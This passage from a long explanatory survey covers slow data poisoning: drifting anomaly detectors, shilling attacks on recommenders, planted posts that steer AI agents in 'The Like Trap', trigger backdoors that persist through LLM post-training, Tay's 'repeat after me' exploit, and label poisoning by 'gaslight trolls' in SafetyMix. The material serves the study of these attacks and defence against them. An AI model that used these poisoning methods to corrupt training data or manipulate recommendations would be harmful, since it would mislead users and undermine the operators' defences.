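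Discarding old data helps a system adapt but also makes slow attacks easier, and it's hard to get the first effect without the second. If a detector averages all the data it has ever seen and already has 100,000 points, it needs another 100,000 before its average moves halfway to a new normal. A detector that keeps only the latest 1,000 points gets all the way there after 1,000. Nelson acknowledges that keeping everything makes the detector considerably less useful, and operators retrain because normal behaviour changes.

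The number of training cycles matters too. The figure of 6,400 assumes that the detector updates after every single point. If it retrains T times during the attack, Nelson's analysis gives

m ≈ n((1 − D/(rT))^(−T) − 1).

For D = 2r, an attacker with four rounds of retraining needs 15,000 points, one with ten rounds needs about 8,300, and one with 52 rounds needs about 6,700. Two rounds aren't enough, however many points the attacker adds, because each round moves the average by less than r. Fifty-two rounds take a year on a weekly schedule but less than eleven days on a five-hour cycle like Composer's.

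### Limiting the attacker's share

These formulas are a worst case because they assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. Kloft and Laskov also worked out what happens when honest users supply some of it and old data fades. Let ν be the attacker's share of the new points, and d the distance that the average has moved so far. Each new point pushes the average forward by νr/n on average, while the honest points, which still cluster around the original average, pull it back by (1 − ν)d/n. The two cancel out when

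d = r × ν/(1 − ν).

The expected shift in the average never exceeds this limit, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who supplies 5% of the new data can move the average by about 0.05r, one who supplies 20% can move it by 0.25r, and moving it by 2r takes two thirds of the data. Limiting the attacker's share of the data protects the system much better than a long memory does. This result is the best theoretical argument for per-user caps, provided that the attacker can't open more accounts.

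Real attacks may not need to move the average very far. Kloft and Laskov used 2,950 normal requests to a research institute's web server and 20 kinds of known attack on web servers. The attacks lay only 0.06r to 0.18r outside the boundary, so an attacker would need to control roughly 5–15% of the traffic. For one attack, the theoretical minimum was 15.2%, and in a simulation the attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. Faking 15% of the traffic would take many requests on a busy site but perhaps only a few hundred on a quiet one.

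At such short distances, the exponential formula also implies little extra protection. Remembering everything raises the number of points an attacker needs only from 150 to 160, as the first row of the table shows. A long memory helps here mostly because n keeps growing, so an attacker who starts later needs more points.

Moving the average a long way has another drawback for the attacker. Once it has moved by 2r, almost all honest data falls outside the boundary, and the operator gets many false alarms. Kloft and Laskov's longer paper, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), also derives limits on the attack when the operator keeps the false alarm rate within bounds.

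### ANTIDOTE

The group that poisoned the network monitor also built a sturdier version of it, described in *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009). This version keeps the weekly retraining but changes how the detector measures variation. Ordinary PCA finds the directions with the greatest variance, and because variance squares every deviation, a few extreme measurements can dominate it. ANTIDOTE instead uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their own median.

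For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3 and the median absolute deviation is 1. Changing the 5 to 50 changes neither, but the standard deviation rises from 1.6 to 21. ANTIDOTE also uses medians to find the centre of the data and to set its alarm threshold.

Without poisoning, ANTIDOTE was nearly as accurate as the original. Under one-week attacks, according to Nelson, floods got past it about half as often as they got past the original. When chaff grew by 1% or 2% a week, fewer than 20% of floods got through after ten weeks. When it grew by 5% or 15% a week, the attacker's success rate peaked after a few weeks and then fell, because ANTIDOTE flagged more and more of the chaff as abnormal and excluded it from the next round of training.

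But the chaff in these tests came from methods designed to fool ordinary PCA, and Nelson leaves open what the best attack on ANTIDOTE would be. Random chaff, the crudest method, may be a clue, because it remained as effective as before. It adds the same amount to roughly half of the measurements, and a median can't separate the altered half from the unaltered half.

### A detector that was harder to shift

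Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, got a more encouraging result with a neural network. Their detector was an autoencoder, which compresses its input into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the original from them. It reconstructs familiar patterns much more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so a large error triggers an alert. They tested it on data from a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore, using ten recorded attacks that involved false sensor readings. In one, a false low reading from a tank's sensor causes the tank to overflow.

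Their imagined attacker knew everything about the model and its retraining schedule, but could only falsify sensor readings, and the plant's controller received the same false readings as the detector. Their algorithms started from readings that raised no alert and moved gradually towards the false ones, retraining the detector after each step. Even so, none of the ten attacks got through at full size. Four got through at reduced size, one of them at about a third of its original strength. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of these. The fourth was by then small enough to pass even without poisoning, and a stricter alert threshold stopped it.

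Physical constraints probably explain much of this. The water level in a tank depends on what flows in and out, so a false reading contradicts the other sensors, and a small network can't learn to accept the contradiction without making mistakes on honest data. Spam and chatbot ratings have no such constraints, and language models are large. Kravchik and Shabtai contrast their result with image and malware classifiers, which are easier to poison.

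The set-up also helped the defender in two ways that fit the theory above. First, the detector kept its old training data and added the new readings to it. In tests on artificial signals, the amount of poison needed grew almost in proportion to the amount of old data, and for the larger attacks it exceeded the amount of clean data. Second, an attack counted as a success only if the poisoned detector raised no false alerts on a separate set of clean readings, which acted as a fixed baseline. An operator who never ran that check might be easier to fool.

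A better search might also have found poison that theirs missed. Failing to find an attack is weaker evidence than finding one, although here the attacker had far more information than a real one would.

### Systems that train continually today

There is still little research on slow poisoning of newer systems. The 2025 survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* lists poisoning spread over multiple learning cycles as a direction for future work, and names fraud detection and recommender systems among the possible targets. But several papers from 2026 examine how poison carries over from one round of training to the next.

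Many continually trained systems keep a store of old examples, called a replay buffer, and mix some into every update so that the model doesn't lose what it has learned. By the arithmetic above, this should make an attack harder. But as *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out, the system reuses the buffer at every future update, so a single corruption in it persists. A detector that forgets old examples will also forget the poisoned ones once the attacker stops.

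An attacker can also exploit the rule for choosing new training data. The network monitor discards unusual data, so poison has to look ordinary. Some malware detectors instead retrain on the samples that differ most from their earlier training data, since those should be the most informative. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) presents an attack designed around this rule. The attacker adds a hidden pattern to harmless programs, and the most unusual of them enter the training set with the correct label, "harmless". The attacker wants the detector to associate the pattern with harmless software and then let through malware that carries it.

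Language models are trained in several stages, and *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines whether poison from an early stage survives the later ones. The researchers poisoned 2% of the examples in the first stage so that the model would behave differently when a prompt contained a trigger, then trained it further using a reward model. The effect faded when the reward model's own training data was clean, but persisted when 5% of that data was also poisoned. So later training can undo earlier poisoning, but only if the attacker hasn't reached the later data too. Where a company builds its reward model from users' ratings, as Meta did with hearts, the attacker may be able to reach that data with an ordinary account.

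## Recommender systems and fake profiles

An ordinary account is also enough to influence a recommender system, the software that suggests films, products or posts to each user. Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the behaviour of people with similar tastes. In a profile injection attack, also called shilling, an attacker opens fake accounts and gives each one a profile, or rating history, of made-up ratings to promote or demote an item.

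### Predicting a rating from similar users

Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested this attack on a classic form of collaborative filtering. To predict how a user will rate a film, the system looks at everyone who has rated it and picks the 20 people most similar to the user, known as neighbours. It then calculates

prediction = m + Σ(w × (r − a)) ÷ Σw

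Here m is the user's own mean rating. For each neighbour, r is their rating of the film, a is their mean rating and w is their similarity to the user. Subtracting a adjusts for people who rate everything generously. The similarity is a correlation, which is close to 1 if two people like and dislike the same films and close to 0 if their ratings are unrelated.

Take a user with a mean of 3.5 and twenty neighbours, each with a similarity of 0.5, who all rated a film 0.5 below their own means. The prediction is 3.0. Now five fakes with a similarity of 0.9 displace five of the neighbours, and each rates the film 2 above its own mean. The weights add up to 15 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.9 = 12, and the prediction becomes

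3.5 + (15 × 0.5 × (−0.5) + 5 × 0.9 × 2) ÷ 12 = 3.94.

With a similarity of only 0.5, the same five fakes would have raised the prediction to 3.63, so a third of the change comes from imitating the user's tastes. The imitation also gets the fakes into the neighbourhood.

A fake profile made without knowledge of a person's ratings would rarely reach a similarity of 0.9 with that person, but honest users often have low similarity to that person too. Two users who have rated only a few of the same films may agree by chance, so Lam and Riedl's system multiplies their similarity by n/50 when they have n films in common and n is below 50. Two honest users with ten films in common keep a fifth of their similarity, while a fake that has rated every film keeps all of its similarity to anyone who has rated at least 50.

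### What the attacker must know

Attackers don't need to see anyone's individual ratings to build a fake profile. *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems* (Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues, 2006) describes four ways to build a profile that promotes an item. All four give the target item the top rating and differ in how they rate the other items.

| Attack | Ratings for other items | What the attacker must know |
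|---|---|---|
| Random | Random, around the site's overall average | The average and spread of all ratings |
| Average | Random, around each item's own average | The average rating of each item the fake rates |
| Bandwagon | Top marks for a few very popular items, random for some others | Which items are popular |
| Segment | Top marks for items that a chosen group likes, bottom marks for some others | What that group likes |

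The average attack is much more effective than the random attack, and many sites publish the average item ratings it needs. The bandwagon attack is nearly as effective as the average attack and requires only common knowledge about which items are popular, because a fake profile that gives high ratings to a few blockbusters will resemble the profiles of many real users.

### A hundred fakes on MovieLens

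Lam and Riedl used about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site that their research group runs. They chose 22 target films, from unreleased and obscure ones to long-standing favourites, and added 25, 50 or 100 fake users, each of whom rated every film on the site.

A hundred fake profiles using the average attack raised the target films' predicted ratings by 1.3 points on the five-point scale. Even 25 fakes, one for every 300 real users, raised them by 1.03 points. The random attack was weaker, raising them by 0.83 points with 100 fakes. Lam and Riedl also counted how many target films appeared in each user's top 40 recommendations, because half of all searches on the site ended within the first 40 results. The average rose from 0.57 before the attack to about eleven after it.

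The average gap between predicted and actual ratings, the usual measure of a recommender's quality, hardly changed, growing by at most 0.023 points in any of the attacks. Lam and Riedl pointed out that an operator could still have caught these fake profiles easily, since real people don't rate 3,404 films, but they expected real attackers to be subtler.

Films with few ratings were the easiest to push into the recommendations. This is a problem for new releases, which start with few ratings and are what sellers most want to promote. Lam and Riedl suggest giving new items initial ratings from a trusted source, such as professional critics. A long-standing MovieLens user was convinced that people were already shilling new films there, but the researchers looked hard and found no evidence of it.

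Lam and Riedl also attacked an item-based algorithm, which compares films instead of people. It predicts your rating of a film from your own ratings of similar films, and treats two films as similar if the same users tend to rate them alike. Fake profiles can change which films seem similar but not how you rated them, and because the prediction is an average of your ratings, it can't exceed the highest of them. A hundred fake profiles using the average attack moved these predictions by only 0.47 points, and even after the strongest attack, users' top 40 lists contained fewer than one target film on average. Lam and Riedl advised operators to prefer the item-based algorithm.

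Williams and colleagues designed the segment attack to get around it. They used a smaller MovieLens dataset with 943 users and added about ten fake profiles, which gave the highest rating to well-known horror films and to the target film. For real users who had rated at least three of those horror films highly, the item-based prediction for the target rose by about 0.6 points. The effect on the average user was unremarkable, but an attacker promoting a horror film mainly cares about horror fans.

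### Manipulation on real sites

According to Van Roy and Yan, somebody manipulated Amazon's recommendations in 2002 so that people who viewed a spiritual guide by a well-known Christian evangelist then saw a suggestion for a sex manual for gay men. The motive may not have been commercial.

Other cases from the period were clearly about money. Lam and Riedl mention that eBay repeatedly had to deal with users who bought good feedback from other members. In June 2001 Sony Pictures admitted that it had promoted several new films with quotes from critics who didn't exist. Those quotes were aimed at film-goers, not an algorithm, but they show that a large company was willing to invent favourable opinions to sell its films.

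### Newer recommenders

Today's recommenders often learn from clicks and purchases instead of star ratings, and many use neural networks. According to *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (2025), collaborative filtering is still central to industrial systems, especially in the early steps that narrow down a huge catalogue.

The main obstacle for attackers now is the number of fake accounts they need. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *IndirectAD* that earlier attacks typically needed fake accounts equal to more than 1% of all users, or more than 10,000 on a site with a million users. Their attack uses at most 0.1%. The fake accounts promote a "trigger" item that the targeted users would probably like anyway, and also interact with the item the attacker wants to sell, so the system learns to associate the two.

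The researchers tried this on three recommenders, two of them neural networks, with four public datasets. On three of the datasets, hardly any targeted users had the promoted item in their top 20 beforehand. With fake profiles equal to 0.1% of users, the item reached the top 20 of at most 1.14% of targeted users. On the fourth dataset, from MovieLens, the item was already in the top 20 for 5–6% of targeted users, and that share rose by about one percentage point at most.

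These effects are much smaller than Lam and Riedl's, although the attacker also had far fewer fake profiles relative to the number of users (ten for about 22,000 Amazon book buyers). Reaching one per cent of a very large shop's customers might still be worth paying for. But Mao and colleagues didn't test the attack against a full set of real-world defences, such as limits on opening accounts and bot-detection software.

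Fake profiles are also getting easier to manage. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) use AI agents to run fake profiles as a team that slows down or changes tactics when the site seems to be filtering its ratings. They report that this was better than earlier attacks at both promoting items and avoiding detection.

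### Why a majority rule doesn't help

A median protects a film's rating only while honest raters outnumber fake ones. In Lam and Riedl's largest attack, only 1.3% of all accounts were fake, but 11 of the 22 target films had fewer than 100 ratings, so 100 fakes would outnumber the honest raters on each of those 11. A personalised recommender is even easier to take over, because each prediction depends on at most 20 neighbours, and 11 fakes among them would be a majority.

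An attacker with too few accounts can also pay other people to use theirs. Resnick and Sami point out in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008) that Digg, a site that ranked articles by its users' votes, gave rise to a side market in paid votes. These votes came from real users, so checking that each account belonged to a different person wouldn't have stopped them.

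Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) proved in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that an operator who judges a few items itself can pick out almost all of the good items, with few bad ones among them, even when most raters are dishonest. The number of items the operator has to check doesn't depend on the total number of items or the share of honest raters. But the number of ratings needed from each rater grows roughly as 1/α³, where α is the honest share. If α falls from a half to a tenth, each rater has to supply about 125 times as many ratings. An attacker who can open accounts freely can make α as small as they like.

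### The Influence Limiter

The Influence Limiter, a defence Resnick and Sami introduced in 2007, gives raters influence over a user's predictions only if their earlier ratings made those predictions more accurate. It makes no assumption about how many raters are honest. Cloudmark similarly scores people who report spam, but Resnick and Sami also proved a limit on how much damage an attacker can do to their system.

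Suppose the system predicts that a user will give a film 3.0 stars. A rater's opinion moves the prediction to 3.4, and the user later gives the film a 4. The rater has cut the error from 1 to 0.6 and earns a credit of 0.4. If the user had given it a 2 instead, the error would have grown from 1 to 1.4, and the rater would have lost 0.4. (Counting errors in stars keeps the arithmetic simple.)

Before counting a new rating, the system calculates how much harm the rating could do if it were wrong. It then scales down the rating's influence so that this harm can't exceed the rater's credit so far plus a small starting allowance, c/n. The operator chooses n, the number of fake accounts the system should withstand, and c, the total damage it should tolerate. No account can do more than c/n of net damage, so n fakes together can't do more than c, however many items they rate. With n = 10,000 and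 c = 10 stars, each new account starts with an allowance of 0.001 stars.

Because the bound limits only net harm, a fake could rate honestly for months and then use all its credit to promote the one product its owner wants to sell. The user's predictions would be no worse on balance, but the attacker would have got what they wanted. Resnick and Sami deliberately chose to limit net harm, because a strict limit on the harm to any single item would also hold back raters with a good record. They acknowledge that the bound also counts only a rating's immediate effect on the current prediction, so an attacker could try to distort later predictions.

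The protection also makes the system ignore most of what honest newcomers tell it at first. A newcomer's allowance grows fastest, doubling with each rating, if the newcomer is right every time and uses all of it. Starting from 0.001 stars, even this newcomer needs ten ratings to get past one star. To withstand ten million fakes instead of ten thousand, the operator would have to start everyone at 0.000001 stars, and the same newcomer would need twenty ratings. This matches Resnick and Sami's general result that the information the system discards from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c).

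In 2008 they proved that no other method can do fundamentally better. Any system that limits the total damage from n fake profiles to c must, in the worst case, discard information from each honest rater, in an amount that also grows with log(n/c).

A lucky guesser looks like an expert for a while. If 1,024 fake profiles guess at random whether a user will like each film, on average one of them will get ten in a row right. With about a million fakes, one will get twenty in a row. The system can't safely rely on any rater until their record is too good to be luck, and the more fakes there are, the longer that takes. With an unlimited number of fakes, it would have to ignore honest raters too. So even the best algorithm needs some limit on how many accounts an attacker can open.

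### The Like Trap

An attacker may not need fake raters if they can get the victim to supply the ratings. *The Like Trap* (Xing, He and Li, September 2026) examines people who let an AI agent run their social media accounts. The attacker writes posts for the agent to like, and each like changes what the recommender shows the agent next.

Xing and colleagues simulated 50 users, one at a time, each played by a language model with a personal profile. The recommender scored every post by

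score = s × (1 + h)

where s is the post's similarity to the user's profile and h is its average similarity to the last five posts the user liked. In each of 400 rounds it drew ten posts at random from the 100 with the highest scores, and the agent could like any of them.

The attacker knew the user's biography and planted 200 posts, all at the start, in five stages of 40. Posts in the first stage closely matched the user's profile. Posts in each later stage matched it less well but closely resembled those in the stage before.

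Suppose an honest post has a similarity of 0.8 to the profile and a last-stage post has 0.68. Before the user likes anything, the honest post ranks higher. Once the user has liked several planted posts, the last-stage post might have an average similarity of 0.95 to them and the honest post 0.54. The last-stage post then ranks higher, with a score of 0.68 × 1.95 = 1.33 against 0.8 × 1.54 = 1.23 for the honest post. As in the slow attack on the network monitor, each step the system accepts makes the next one look more normal.

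The stages appeared in order with all six language models that Xing and colleagues tried, including three versions of GPT-5.4. Depending on the model, last-stage posts first filled half of the feed at about round 180 to 250 on average. Between 48 and 68 of the 200 planted posts got into the top 100 only because of earlier likes. The attack also worked on OpenClaw, a real AI agent, in the same simulated network. Agents told to seek variety were much less vulnerable, and a recommender that gave less weight to past likes was slower to show the later stages.

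The last-stage posts were simply further from the user's interests, although readers might infer from the study's name that the posts led agents towards something harmful. Xing and colleagues also describe a version that steers the agent towards a particular post, but give no results for it.

The stages may matter less than the design implies. Planted last-stage posts alone still reached 40 of the 50 users, and adding earlier stages raised this to all 50. Two of the models liked the planted posts only about as often as the honest ones, which was still enough for the attack to work.

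The simulated network was also a fairly easy target. It had about 2,000 honest posts, so the attacker's 200 made up 9% of the total, a share that would be very hard to reach on a large platform. It left out the age of posts and other users' reactions, both of which can affect what a real feed shows. It also removed each post from the rankings once the agent had liked it. This shrank the supply of honest posts that suited the user, so some drift towards less relevant posts would probably have happened without an attacker.

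## Chatbots that learn from the public: Tay and BlenderBot 3

A chatbot can learn to talk the way its users do. The best-known example is Tay, which Microsoft launched on 23 March 2016 and shut down within a day because it was tweeting racist and sexist abuse. There is little public evidence that Tay learned this abuse from users, and many of its worst tweets have a simpler explanation. Many people nevertheless remember Tay as a bot that internet trolls taught to be a Nazi, and Microsoft's *Six Security Considerations for Machine Learning Solutions* calls the attack an early example of data poisoning, which may be right.

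### What happened to Tay

Microsoft designed Tay to talk like a teenager and let anyone chat with it on Twitter and two messaging apps. Before the launch, a Microsoft researcher said Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, according to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*. Users of the message boards 4chan and 8chan soon joined in. Two days after the launch, Microsoft apologised. It blamed a "coordinated attack" and admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack" (CNN, 2016).

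Anyone could tell Tay to "repeat after me", and it would then tweet whatever they wrote. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) searched through Tay's more than 96,000 tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of this kind. In one exchange published by BuzzFeed News, a user tried to draw Tay into an antisemitic remark, got a polite refusal, and then used "repeat after me" instead. This is a malicious prompt rather than poisoning, because the words came straight from the user and a bot that had never learned from anyone could have tweeted them.

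In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), a security blogger analysed tens of thousands of tweets and concluded that users had dictated almost all of the offensive ones. The post also cites Russell Thomas, a doctoral student who argued that "repeat after me" was a leftover rule from an open-source chatbot library. If so, the function did not involve machine learning.

But users didn't dictate everything Tay said. When somebody asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". A later account in the AI Incident Database presents this as a sign that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language, but the sentence could also have come from the public data Microsoft used to build Tay. To settle this, you would need to know what Tay would have replied at launch or find the user messages it had learned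 from, and none of these reports includes either. Tay also called feminism a "cancer" and tweeted "i love feminism now" within the same 15 hours, so its output doesn't seem to have shifted steadily in one direction.

Microsoft's statements don't settle whether Tay's inappropriate responses came from learning or from its repeat function. In one quoted by The Verge, the company attributed them to Tay's learning. In another, in DW's *A racist machine*, it complained that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", which sounds more like the repeat function. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, mentioned a specific vulnerability in the apology but, as BBC's *Tay* noted, didn't explain what it was. Microsoft never disclosed whether Tay's model changed during those hours, which messages it learned from, or how many accounts took part. The company had filtered Tay's initial data, but CNN observed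 that the same filtering didn't seem to apply to what Tay picked up afterwards.

So Tay is good evidence that strangers will organise to corrupt a public chatbot within hours, but poor evidence of how much they can teach it. Microsoft had reason to expect better, because 40 million people in China were already using a similar bot, XiaoIce, without such trouble. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, attributes the difference to censorship of the Chinese web, where the authorities would probably have shut down the trolls.

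### BlenderBot 3

In August 2022, Meta released a chatbot designed to learn from the public, and it published far more about how this learning worked than Microsoft had for Tay. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 175 billion parameters that could search the internet and that any adult in the United States could talk to on a public website. Users could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, they could choose a reason, such as "off topic" or "rude", and sometimes suggest what the bot should have written.

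Shuster and colleagues mention Tay as an example of what hostile users can do. BlenderBot 3 didn't update its model during conversations. Meta planned to collect conversations first and retrain in large batches, so a troll couldn't change the model for the next visitor, and researchers had time to filter the data. A separate safety classifier checked both the user's messages and the bot's, and the bot changed the subject if one looked unsafe.

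The filtering mattered because a lot of the data was bad. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers judged 31% of a sample of human messages to be of poor quality. Of those, 42% were rude or inappropriate, or about 13% of the whole sample. The rest were off topic, nonsensical or poor in some other way. Most of these users probably weren't trying to influence BlenderBot's next version, so the figures don't measure poisoning, but without filtering, a chatbot that learned to imitate its users would have learned from all of these messages.

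### The SafetyMix experiment

Ju and colleagues built a test called SafetyMix to find out how well a system can learn when many of its teachers are hostile. The system is a classifier that learns to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. Simulated users supply both the messages and the labels, and come in seven types:

| Type of user | Messages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | Ordinary, both safe and unsafe | Correct |
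| Troll | Ordinary, both safe and unsafe | Wrong 80% of the time |
| Master troll | Difficult, both safe and unsafe | Wrong 80% of the time |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary, both safe and unsafe | Random 80% of the time |
| Safe troll | Ordinary and difficult, both safe and unsafe | Always "safe" |
| Unsafe troll | Ordinary and difficult, both safe and unsafe | Always "unsafe" |
| Gaslight troll | Difficult and unsafe only | Always "safe" |

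The difficult messages came from crowdworkers whom earlier researchers had asked to fool a classifier. An unsafe message might contain no swear words and be offensive only to someone who understands its meaning.

In each experiment, half of the users were helpers and half were trolls of a single type. Each user supplied about ten messages, and the classifier learned from 200. Ju and colleagues then tested it on 900 safe and 100 unsafe messages with correct labels. They averaged the error rates for safe and unsafe messages, so a classifier that called everything safe would have an error rate of 50% rather than 10%.

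When all the users were helpers, the classifier's error rate was 4%. When half were ordinary trolls, who flipped 80% of their labels, about 40% of all labels were wrong and the error rate rose to 31%. Removing all the mislabelled messages and no others lowered the error rate to 8%, but this is possible only in an experiment where the researchers know which labels are wrong. The rate didn't return to 4% because the classifier had less data to learn from.

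### Judging a message or a whole record

A real operator has to guess which labels are wrong. For all their filters, Ju and colleagues first split the training data into several parts. For each part, they trained a model on the other parts and treated a user's label as suspect if it disagreed with the model's prediction.

The simplest filter removes every message with a suspicious label. This reduced the error rate with ordinary trolls from 31% to 19%. But it treats a helper's odd message and a troll's lie the same if the model rates them equally doubtful, even though the troll may have told eight other lies.

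Another filter removed everything from users with too many suspicious labels. It lowered the error rate only to 23%, partly because it also discarded the trolls' correct labels. Combining the two filters worked best, with an error rate of 12%. The combined filter removed everything from the worst users, then removed suspicious messages from the rest.

The combined filter found 83% of the bad messages, but only 54% of what it removed was bad. In a training set of 200 messages with 80 bad ones, it would remove about 66 bad messages and 57 good ones. The classifier would learn from only 77 messages, but 18% of them would be bad instead of 40%. Here, removing most of the bad messages was worth losing many good ones.

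Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method that uses a person's record without banning anyone outright. It scores each message x by

score(x) = α × f(x) + (1 − α) × g(x)

Here f(x) is the probability the model gives the label the user chose, and g(x) is the average of f over the same user's other messages. α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the message itself counts. The filter removes messages that score below a threshold.

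Suppose α is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5, and two users each submit a message whose label has a 55% probability of being right, according to the model. One user averages 0.9 on their other messages, so this message scores 0.725 and the filter keeps it. The other averages 0.2, so their message scores 0.375 and the filter removes it. A filter that scored each message alone would have treated them the same. The soft method's error rate was 15% with ordinary trolls and 4% with only helpers, so it did no measurable harm when there were no trolls.

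All of these methods rely on trolls using the same account repeatedly. Someone who opens a new account for every lie has no record to judge, and Ju and colleagues didn't test that case.

### When the filter learns from the attackers

The filters failed completely against gaslight trolls, who send only subtle unsafe messages and mark them all as safe:

| Defence | Error with helpers only | Error with 50% ordinary trolls | Error with 50% gaslight trolls |
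|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Reverse suspicious labels | 6% | 23% | 29% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove suspicious users and messages | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Soft per-user score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Every filter left the classifier less accurate than it was with no defence. Another method kept every message but blended its label with the classifier's own prediction, and it only matched the undefended error rate of 21%. Training on only the honest half of the data would have lowered the error rate to 5%, but the filters couldn't separate that half from the rest.

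The filter learns from the users it is supposed to judge. Half of its training examples are unsafe messages labeled "safe", so they all push it toward the same error. A model that learns this error will agree with the next gaslight troll, whose record then looks perfect. It may disagree with a helper who correctly marks a borderline message as unsafe, which makes the helper look dishonest. Since gaslight trolls mark everything as safe, helpers are also the only source of the "unsafe" labels the classifier needs.

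Ordinary trolls are easier to catch because they contradict themselves. They give correct labels a fifth of the time, and otherwise mark good examples as bad and bad ones as good. Their correct labels, added to the helpers', give the filter a majority of correct examples to learn from. In a separate test that varied the share of wrong labels, the classifier did no better than chance once half the labels were wrong.

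By Ju and colleagues' figures, the filter that removed suspicious messages caught only 12% of the gaslight trolls' messages, and 71% of what it removed came from helpers. At those rates, with 100 messages from each side, it would remove about 12 from the trolls and 29 from the helpers, raising the trolls' share of the data from 50% to 55%. The soft method did about as badly, with 78% of its removals coming from helpers.

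This can't be the whole explanation, though. The filter that removed entire users never removed a helper in this setting, and it caught 63% of the trolls' messages, but its error rate was the highest of all. Ju and colleagues don't explain why. They suspect the filters had trouble partly because nobody in the data labelled any subtle unsafe messages correctly. Another possible cause is that the trolls had also corrupted the small validation set, labelled by the same mix of users, that the researchers used to decide when to stop training and which settings to use.

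Ju and colleagues are probably right to consider gaslight trolls a realistic threat. Chatbot users don't normally label their own messages, so a system that learns from every message in effect labels them all acceptable. The obvious remedy is to judge users against something they can't influence, such as a model trained only on examples the operator has checked. Resnick and Sami's Influence Limiter similarly judges raters against the ratings of the person receiving the recommendations.

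Ju and colleagues tested their method on real conversations using a safety classifier that earlier researchers had trained on other data, so BlenderBot's users had had no chance to poison it. Crowdworkers labelled 527 human messages from 81 conversations, with three people judging each message, and the researchers checked how well the classifier's scores picked out the bad ones. Taking the user's other messages into account gave better results than judging each message alone, for several values of α. This supports using a user's whole record, but it doesn't show that a filter trained on the users' own data would have worked. The test also measured only whether the method could find bad messages, not whether a chatbot would learn better without them.

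### What Meta did with the conversations

Meta trained a new version, BlenderBot 3x, on the public's conversations. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju et al., 2023) describes a collection of more than 353,000 conversations. About 30% of participants had what the researchers called adversarial conversations, in which the safety classifier flagged more than 5% of the messages. Crowdworkers judged about 45% of human messages in these conversations to be good, compared with 75% in the others.

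Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback from people who were rude to the bot was genuine. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers approved of 81% of the bot messages that users had liked and 77% of those that had no rating, a small difference but in the direction that honest ratings would produce. Feedback from ordinary users was noisy too. Across all conversations, crowdworkers thought that more than half of the messages users had marked as nonsensical were good.

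The team used about 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to train a reward model, which classified responses as good or bad with 80.7% accuracy. Filtering out users who often disagreed with the model, as in SafetyMix, raised this only to 82.0%. A reward model trained on only about 23,000 labels from paid crowdworkers reached 88.8%. The comparison favours the crowdworkers somewhat, because they also labelled the test messages. Still, paying for trusted labels helped much more than cleaning up untrusted ones, and combining the two raised accuracy only slightly further, to 89.2%.

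Xu and colleagues also trained a smaller version of the chatbot to imitate everything users wrote, which is the approach people usually blame for Tay's behaviour. Its approval score from the reward model fell from 83.3% to 79.0%. Training on the bot's own past messages raised the score to 90.4%, provided that the reward model first sorted them into good examples to copy and bad ones to avoid. Because the same reward model sorted the messages and scored the results, the team relied on human judges for the final version.

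For that version, the team labeled the bot's messages with both the reward model and an updated safety classifier. They again judged users by their records, throwing out good examples from conversations with users who had written unsafe messages. After three rounds of training, crowdworkers rated 94.4% of the new model's responses as good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. The ratings covered 213 conversations that had been safe up to that point, so they don't measure how the model handles trolls. Members of the public gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of the new model's messages, up from 2.12%.

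BlenderBot 3x shows that a chatbot can improve by learning from a crowd that includes many hostile people, if the operator decides what counts as a good answer. It is weaker evidence about poisoning, because Xu and colleagues don't report any organised attempt to teach the model something false. The number of hostile users also depended on publicity. Meta saw far fewer adversarial conversations when it tested the bot with a small advertising campaign before launch than after the bot had appeared in the news. An operator who tests a filter on early users may therefore get a misleadingly good result.

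## One user's upvotes and downvotes: the LLM Hypnosis experiment

Meta's work on BlenderBot 3 left open whether a user could teach a chatbot a particular falsehood. Hilel and colleagues tested this in a July 2025 paper, revised in 2026. They invented a jungle animal called a "wag" and tried to get a language model to treat it as real, using only the prompts and thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks available to an ordinary user.

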